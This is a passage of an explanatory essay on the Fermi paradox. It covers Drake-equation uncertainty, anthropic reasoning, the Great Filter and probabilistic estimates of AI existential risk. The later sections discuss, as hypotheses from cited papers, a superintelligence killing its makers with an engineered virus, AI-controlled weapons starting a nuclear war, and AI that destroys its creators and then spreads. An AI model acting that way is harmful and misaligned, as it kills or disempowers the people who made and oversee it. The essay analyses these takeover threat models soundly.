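| Life starts on every habitable planet | 10% |
| Life starts on 16 percent of them | 17% |
| Uncertain, averaging about 9 percent | 23% |
| Log-normal rate, as rerun by Lumina | 48% |
| Separate wide ranges for λ, V and t | 84% |

One critic prefers an fl between 0.01 and 1 and more generous values for several other factors. These values give a 6 percent chance that N is below 1 and practically no chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe.

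The objection weakens the claim that we are alone in the observable universe much more than the claim that we are alone in the galaxy. With the other factors at their medians, N falls below 1 once fl is below about one in 3,000, and if other factors are low enough, N can be below 1 even if life starts everywhere. Being alone in the observable universe requires an fl below about one in 30 trillion. Anyone who can rule out such values can dismiss the 38 percent probability that we are alone in the observable universe.

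It's hard to see how anyone could rule them out yet. The case for an fl above 0.01 relies on Lineweaver and Davis's lower limit of 13 percent, most of which came from their prior. The philosopher Christopher Cowie argues that to be confident in a high value, we would need either a sample of other planets or a known chemical pathway from non-life to life, and we have neither. *Optimism in the Search for Extraterrestrial Life* (Cowie, 2025) points out that water and the right elements are also prerequisites for spaghetti bolognese, but their abundance is no reason to expect it on other planets.

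Ignorance doesn't justify a spread of exactly 50 orders of magnitude either, so the 38 percent figure is not a measurement. But the argument works with much less uncertainty. Someone who is 90 percent sure that life starts easily, and assigns the other 10 percent to an fl below 10^−20, should give an empty observable universe a probability of about 10 percent, which is still far higher than 3.7 × 10^−44.

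Critics also say the method is biased towards an empty universe, because fl can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small. Discovering a new way for life to start might widen the range of possible rates, which in this model would make life rarer on average, even though an extra route can only make life more likely. The remedy is to raise the median as well as widen the range. By the same arithmetic as before, raising the median by ten orders of magnitude would lower the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from about 39 percent to about 32 percent.

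New evidence could change these numbers quickly. Lumina calculated the effect of finding life on Saturn's moon Titan, assuming that it had started independently and that moons should count as possible homes for life. The chance that N is below 1 fell from 48.5 percent to 6.6 percent. As with Mars, a second origin so close to Earth would all but rule out the possibility that life almost never starts.

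### Counting humanity as evidence

Baak and Snoek think humanity's existence is already evidence against the lowest values. They build on Whitmire (2022), who, in *Abiogenesis*, attacked Carter's argument that observers would find life on their own planet however rare life was. Whitmire objected that this reasoning would make any known fact useless as evidence. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and it then lands heads three times. The heads have already happened, but one should still ask how probable they were before the tosses. That probability is 1/8 for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed coin, so the chance that the coin is fair falls from 1/2 to 1/9. Whitmire says one should likewise ask how probable life on Earth was before it began.

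*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (Whitmire 2025) estimates how likely life is to start quickly on a habitable planet. The origin of life depends on chemistry, while a planet's habitable period depends mostly on its star. By Carter's point about unrelated timescales, life should therefore start either much faster than a planet's habitable period or much more slowly. As a check on this reasoning, Whitmire compared the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive isotopes with the length of a year and found only 38 within a factor of ten of it. Life on Earth was nearly certain if life starts quickly, but had a chance of less than one in ten if it starts slowly. Starting from even odds, the fact that life exists on Earth raises the probability that life starts quickly to above 91 percent.

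The coin is a poor comparison for Earth because someone would have seen it land tails, but nobody would have been here to notice if Earth had stayed lifeless. Cowie compares our position to drawing a marble from a bag in which any marble turns red when touched. You can't infer from the red marble in your hand how many of the others are red.

Whitmire's best reply is an analogy with conception. If your parents had an 85 percent chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1 percent chance with it, and both were equally likely beforehand, your existence makes it about 99 percent likely that they used none. That inference seems right, but it works because the world contains many couples of both kinds, and most children come from couples who weren't using contraception. The abiogenesis question, by contrast, is whether life starts easily on Earth-like planets in general. If it were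 hard everywhere, the few observers who existed would still find life on their own planet.

Baak and Snoek use the idea more modestly, requiring only that at least one civilization exist somewhere in the observable universe. If the expected number there is n, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n), which drops to 5 percent when n is 0.051. They exclude lower values of n from the distribution. This reduces the chance that N is below 1 in the Milky Way from 48 to 32 percent, and the chance that n is below 1 in the observable universe from 26 to 2.4 percent.

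Cutting the distribution off at 0.051 is crude, since a value just below that is hardly less credible than one just above. But the proper Bayesian method, weighting each value by its chance of producing at least one civilization, would lower the 2.4 percent further, to below 1 percent.

The more serious problem is that Baak and Snoek count only the stars in the observable universe. Its edge marks how far light has had time to travel to Earth, and there is no reason to think that stars stop there. If the whole universe has a billion times as many stars, observers are likely to exist somewhere even if n is a billion times smaller than Baak and Snoek's limit. Redoing their calculation with this smaller limit raises the 2.4 percent to about 14 percent. With 10^30 times as many stars, it rises to about 24 percent, close to the original 26. In an infinite universe, observers would exist somewhere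 no matter how rare life was, and the limit would disappear.

Baak and Snoek's conclusion therefore holds only if the universe is not much larger than the part we can see, or if there is some further reason to count one's own existence as evidence that observers are common. One such reason would be the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that favours hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. Baak and Snoek acknowledge that philosophers and statisticians disagree about their premise. Even if they are right, the silence of the Milky Way would not be surprising, given a 32 percent chance that N is below 1.

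### Whether the paradox dissolves

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended the paper's title with an analogy in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club*. God flips a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is 5 billion, but someone who sees no aliens has no paradox to explain, because the coin landed tails.

Others reply that this makes the silence unsurprising without explaining it. Anyone could give the optimists' and pessimists' estimates a 50 percent chance each of being right and conclude that an empty galaxy is no longer surprising, without learning which factor is small or why.

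Showing that the optimists' confidence was unjustified still removes the paradox. It also removes a motive for believing strange explanations, such as that every civilization hides or destroys itself. These explanations have to hold for almost every civilization, because even a few exceptions could be visible. Sandberg and colleagues showed that the silence doesn't force anyone to accept such an explanation, but they did not show that these explanations are false. They also stressed that they had described the state of human knowledge and had not shown that humanity is alone.

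The argument answers Hart less well than the 52 percent suggests, because N can be below 1 even if millions of civilizations existed in the past. Rarity alone answers Hart only if the expected number of civilizations that have ever arisen in the Milky Way is below 1. Over 10 billion years, with the other factors at their medians, that requires an fl below about one in 30 million. Under the prior that Sandberg and colleagues used, the probability of this is about 44 percent, so their argument still works against Hart's version of the paradox. It doesn't help someone who is sure that fl is above 0.01. With the same medians, that person should expect more than 300,000 civilizations to have arisen in the galaxy, and still has to explain why none came here.

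## What the silence implies for humanity's future and for AI risk

If hundreds of thousands of civilizations have arisen in the Milky Way and none has settled it, something stops nearly all of them, and it may stop humanity too. The economist Robin Hanson set out this worry in *The Great Filter* (1998), which lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads across space: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and finally expansion. As far as anyone can see, no life around a billion trillion stars has completed all nine steps, so at least one must be extremely improbable. The Great Filter is Hanson's term for whatever makes a given planet so unlikely to produce a civilization that spreads visibly.

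The silence limits only the product of two probabilities, that of reaching humanity's stage and that of then spreading. If the first is high, the second must be tiny. In 1996, replying to someone who suspected that uncontrolled AI was the filter, Hanson wrote that if the filter lies ahead, humanity has a one in 10^20 chance of starting a wave of expansion. Even a small part of the filter ahead would be worrying. In *Beware Future Filters* he calculated that if a tenth of it lies ahead, measured in orders of magnitude, the chance is below 1 percent (a tenth of 20 orders of magnitude is a factor of 100).

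A filter ahead of us need not mean extinction, because travel between stars might be impractical, or every civilization might prefer to stay home. Hanson doubted the second explanation, because a few dissenters would be enough to start settling other stars.

In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom hoped that Mars would turn out to be lifeless. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that the improbable step that explains the silence is the origin of life, and gives 5 percent each to a later step in evolution and to a step still ahead of humanity. Finding microbes on Mars with a separate origin would practically eliminate the first possibility and leave the other two at 50 percent each. A fossil vertebrate would be worse news, since it would also eliminate most of the second. Either discovery would raise our estimate of the danger ahead without changing the danger itself.

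### What the silence changes

Sandberg and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. They updated the distributions behind their 52 percent estimate using several versions of the Fermi observation.

| Evidence | Chance N is below 1 | Chance N is below 10^−10 | Median fl | Median L (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million |
| No civilization at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
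| No civilization within 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 3 × 10^−6 | 450,000 |
| No civilization using most of a galaxy's starlight | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10^−19 | 900,000 |
| No settlement of our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10^−38 | 1 million |

For the third row, the chance of finding no civilization within a distance d is e^(−4πNd³/3V), where V is the volume of the galaxy. The formula printed in the preprint is one minus this, which is the chance of finding at least one. The last row relies on Hart's premise that civilizations can and do travel between stars.

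Depending on the evidence, the median estimate of fl, the fraction of suitable planets where life arises, falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37. The median estimate of L, the length of time civilizations remain detectable, falls by a factor of about 2 at most. The silence is therefore mainly evidence that life is rare, and is only weak evidence about how long civilizations last.

A simplified case shows why silence mainly changes our estimate of the most uncertain factor. Suppose the sky is silent only if fl × L is below 1, with L log-uniform from 100 to 10 billion years and fl log-uniform over the 100 orders of magnitude below 1. If L is 100 years, fl must be below 10^−2, which has a 98 percent probability. If L is 10 billion years, fl must be below 10^−10, which still has a 90 percent probability. Silence therefore favours the shortest L over the longest by only 98 to 90. But if fl spans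 just 10 orders of magnitude, those probabilities become 80 percent and zero, and silence is strong evidence against a long L.

Sandberg and colleagues acknowledged that their conclusion can fail if the factors in humanity's past are uncertain by less than about seven orders of magnitude, or if fc is radically uncertain. Their argument is therefore compatible with Bostrom's. A second origin of life on Mars would remove most of the uncertainty in fl, and the silence would then have to be evidence against something else.

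Their distributions leave little room for an extreme filter ahead, since fc is never below 0.01 and L is never below 100 years, but adding one would not change much. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a filter so strong that virtually no civilization ever spreads, and a 50 percent chance of an empty sky without such a filter. Seeing an empty sky raises the probability of the filter from 10 percent to 18 percent. Someone who relied on point estimates, and thought an empty sky almost impossible without the filter, would have to raise it to nearly 100 percent.

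### Whether our own existence is evidence

These calculations do not use humanity's existence as evidence. One way to include it is the self-indication assumption, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers in our situation that the hypothesis predicts. Grace (2010) applied this assumption to the Great Filter in *SIA doomsday* and concluded that the filter is probably ahead of us.

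Two hypothetical galaxies are equally probable and have a million habitable planets each. In the first, a planet has a one in a million chance of reaching humanity's stage, and any civilization that gets there spreads. In the second, every planet reaches that stage, but each civilization has only a one in a million chance of spreading. Both should produce about one expanding civilization, so we can't distinguish them by counting expanding civilizations. But the second has a million times as many civilizations like ours, so the self-indication assumption favours it by a million to one.

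Hanson had adopted the assumption partly because it blocks an older doomsday argument, which infers from the number of people born so far that humanity will probably end fairly soon. After reading Grace, he wrote in *Very Bad News* that he had drastically raised his estimate of existential risk.

*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) calculates the size of the shift for civilizations that spread between galaxies. Let γ be the rate at which civilizations reach humanity's stage, q the chance that one later expands, and v its expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The fraction of space still unoccupied is e^(−γqv³s), where s depends on the history of the universe. The number of civilizations in humanity's position is therefore proportional to γe^(−γqv³s). With a log-uniform prior on γ that covers a wide enough range, averaging over γ gives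 a weight proportional to 1/(qv³). The self-indication assumption thus divides the prior probability of each value of q by q, and that of each value of v by v³.

Someone who was undecided between a q of 50 percent and a q of 0.5 percent should now be 99 percent sure of the lower value. If q is the product of several independent challenges that every civilization faces, the chance of passing each one falls in the same way. Surveys of the sky can't reverse this shift, but engineers can test a related prediction. Someone undecided between maximum speeds of 10 and 90 percent of the speed of light should be 99.9 percent sure of the slower one. If very fast spacecraft prove practical, that would count against both the assumption and the more pessimistic view of human survival.

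*SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace does not account for time. Many civilizations could be at humanity's stage today without any filter ahead, if none has yet had time to spread. But they would all need to have reached this stage at nearly the same time, which is hard to believe because the ages of stars differ by billions of years.

The self-indication assumption has a more serious problem. A civilization that spread through space might have enough computing power to simulate vast numbers of people with experiences like ours, and the assumption would favour that possibility even more strongly than a galaxy full of doomed civilizations. Anyone who accepts the assumption should then conclude that they are probably simulated. They would have no particular reason to expect a filter ahead of civilizations in the unsimulated world, though their own simulation might still end soon. Anyone who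 finds that conclusion absurd has a reason to doubt the assumption.

*Where Is Everybody?* (2026) shows how much depends on this choice. The AI model Claude simulated two million universes for the analysis, which it carried out in October 2026 for the business professor Ethan Mollick. If we draw no conclusions from humanity's existence, the chance that we are alone in the Milky Way is 73 percent. If we reason as though we were picked at random from everyone in every civilization, it is 54 percent. If we give more weight to universes with more civilizations like ours, it is below 1 percent.

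No other single assumption made as much difference. The astronomical evidence ruled out a visibly settled galaxy, which had started with a 36 percent probability, but left the other explanations in almost their original proportions. Being alone had started at 47 percent, which is 73 percent of the remaining 64 percent. When Claude varied its other assumptions at random, 90 percent of the results fell between 26 and 78 percent.

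### Civilizations that expand

Hanson later developed a model in which the filter can be mostly in the past even though other civilizations are spreading elsewhere. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that humanity seems to have appeared early. Many stars will far outlast the Sun, and if intelligence requires several hard steps, planets with more time are much more likely to complete them. On most assumptions, more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today.

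Their explanation is that once expanding civilizations have filled the universe, no newcomer can arise in empty space, so any civilization that finds the sky empty must have arrived early. They estimated that expanding civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and that humanity's descendants might meet one in 200 million to two billion years. On this account, we can't see them because they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light. If they were close enough for their light to have reached us, in most cases they would have arrived soon after it and prevented us from evolving.

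The model also quantifies the conflict between hopes for SETI and hopes for humanity. If each quiet civilization has some chance of becoming an expanding one, that chance must be below about one in 10,000 for the Milky Way to have ever had, on average, even one other quiet civilization. It must be below about one in 10 million for one to be active now, even if quiet civilizations last a million years. Someone who thinks humanity is typical and has a 1 percent chance of spreading should expect to find nobody else in the galaxy.

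The case for these figures depends on whether the puzzle that motivates them is real. By the same calculation, the puzzle disappears only if intelligence took fewer than three hard steps and planets also stay suitable for advanced life for less than about 50 billion years. The second condition would rule out most of the time offered by small, long-lived stars.

### AI as the filter

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett proposes that AI is a filter still ahead of us. Superintelligent AI might arrive within decades, while a self-sufficient settlement on another planet could take centuries, and Garrett expects other civilizations to develop the two technologies in the same order. Before a civilization settled another planet, AI-controlled weapons could start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence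 could kill its makers with an engineered virus. Garrett infers an L of 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other factors, 0.01 new civilizations appear each year, which gives an N of 1 or 2.

Radio silence doesn't require such a short L. At the same rate, an L of a million years gives an N of 10,000, and there would still probably be no civilization within 500 light years. The absence of settlers is harder to explain, because even 99 percent self-destruction would leave 10,000 survivors out of every million civilizations. At Garrett's rate, 100 million civilizations would have arisen in 10 billion years. To explain their absence, AI would have to stop all but about one of them, across different species, political systems and ways of building AI. Bostrom similarly argued that a technology could be the filter only if virtually every civilization discovered it and the discovery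 almost always ended in disaster.

A modest danger can reach that standard if it lasts long enough. In an example from *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the chance of destruction is one in a thousand each year. Half of all civilizations are gone after about 700 years, and only one in 10^24 is still communicating after 56,000 years. At that rate, it would take about 18,000 years to reduce 100 million civilizations to one. This assumes that the danger stays constant and that no civilization escapes it in the meantime. If civilizations need 1,000 years to start settling other stars, 37 percent survive long enough to do it.

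AI also differs from a virus or a nuclear war because it might outlive its makers and spread. Garrett accepts that a post-biological civilization would be well suited to space travel, so his explanation works only if the disaster also destroys the machines or the machines stay at home. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that self-replicating probes need AI to function, and that once they exist, a later disaster at home no longer explains why nobody has come.

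Recent papers discuss reasons why the machines might not spread. Dougan (2026), in *The Great Filter hypothesis*, expects falling birth rates to end intelligent species, and expects their machines to stop working afterwards because machines will never be conscious. It isn't clear why consciousness would matter, since a probe that copies itself only has to carry out its instructions. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses a proposal by Popov that AI would make civilizations more rational and so less interested in expanding for prestige or romance. The paper argues in response that what is rational depends on one's goals, and that a civilization with AI and autonomous industry would have little reason not to send at least a few quiet probes or archives. Such probes might escape notice, in which case AI would explain why expansion is hard to see without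 having to destroy anyone.

An AI that kills its makers and then expands would leave the galaxy as visibly settled as a civilization that kept its AI under control and expanded. We therefore can't infer from the silence which of these outcomes is more likely. The self-indication assumption doesn't make the first more likely than the second either, because it favours hypotheses on which nothing expands. At most, it raises the probability of disasters that leave nothing behind to spread.

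### Applying the method to AI risk

Estimates of AI risk therefore have to come mainly from arguments about AI itself. One well-known estimate, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, has a form much like the Drake equation. He divided the argument for catastrophe into six premises, each conditional on the ones before, beginning with whether anyone will build advanced AI that makes plans and understands its strategic position. According to EA Crux Project's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*, he first estimated about a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and later raised it to more than 10 percent because AI had progressed faster than he expected.

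*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay that Bates posted under the name Froolow, replaced single probabilities for Carlsmith's premises with distributions. The best estimate of the risk was 1.6 percent, and the risk was more likely than not to be below 3 percent. Bates entered the essay in a contest that had used error bars of 7 to 35 percent.

The analogy with the empty galaxy does not hold here. In the toy galaxy, uncertainty left the average at 100 civilizations but raised the chance of an empty galaxy, because that chance depends on N through the curve e^(−N). The chance of one catastrophe on one planet is the average of the product of the six probabilities. If they are independent, that equals the product of their averages, so spreading out each probability without changing its average leaves the risk unchanged.

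The 1.6 percent figure is lower because it is a geometric mean of the odds, which gives much less weight to the worst cases. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that we live in a world where the risk is 50 percent, and a 90 percent chance that the risk is 0.5 percent. The median risk is 0.5 percent, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 0.8 percent. But the overall probability of catastrophe is 5.45 percent, and that is the figure to use when deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

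Readers raised this issue in the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*. One defended the geometric mean of odds as a good default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, while noting that Toby Ord had objected to the practice. Another asked whether a geometric mean over possible worlds means anything. The defence applies when several people are estimating the same probability and their disagreements are partly error, but not when one person is uncertain which world they live in, because the correct probability is then the ordinary average.

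The finding that the risk is probably below 3 percent can still be true, and it is useful for deciding what to study, since learning which kind of world we live in could change the estimate a great deal. But Carlsmith's premises may not be independent. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to align may also expect a misaligned AI to be hard to stop. If two probabilities are equally likely to be both 10 percent or both 90 percent, each averages 50 percent. Multiplying those averages gives 25 percent, but the product actually averages 41 percent, so accounting for this correlation would raise the estimated risk.
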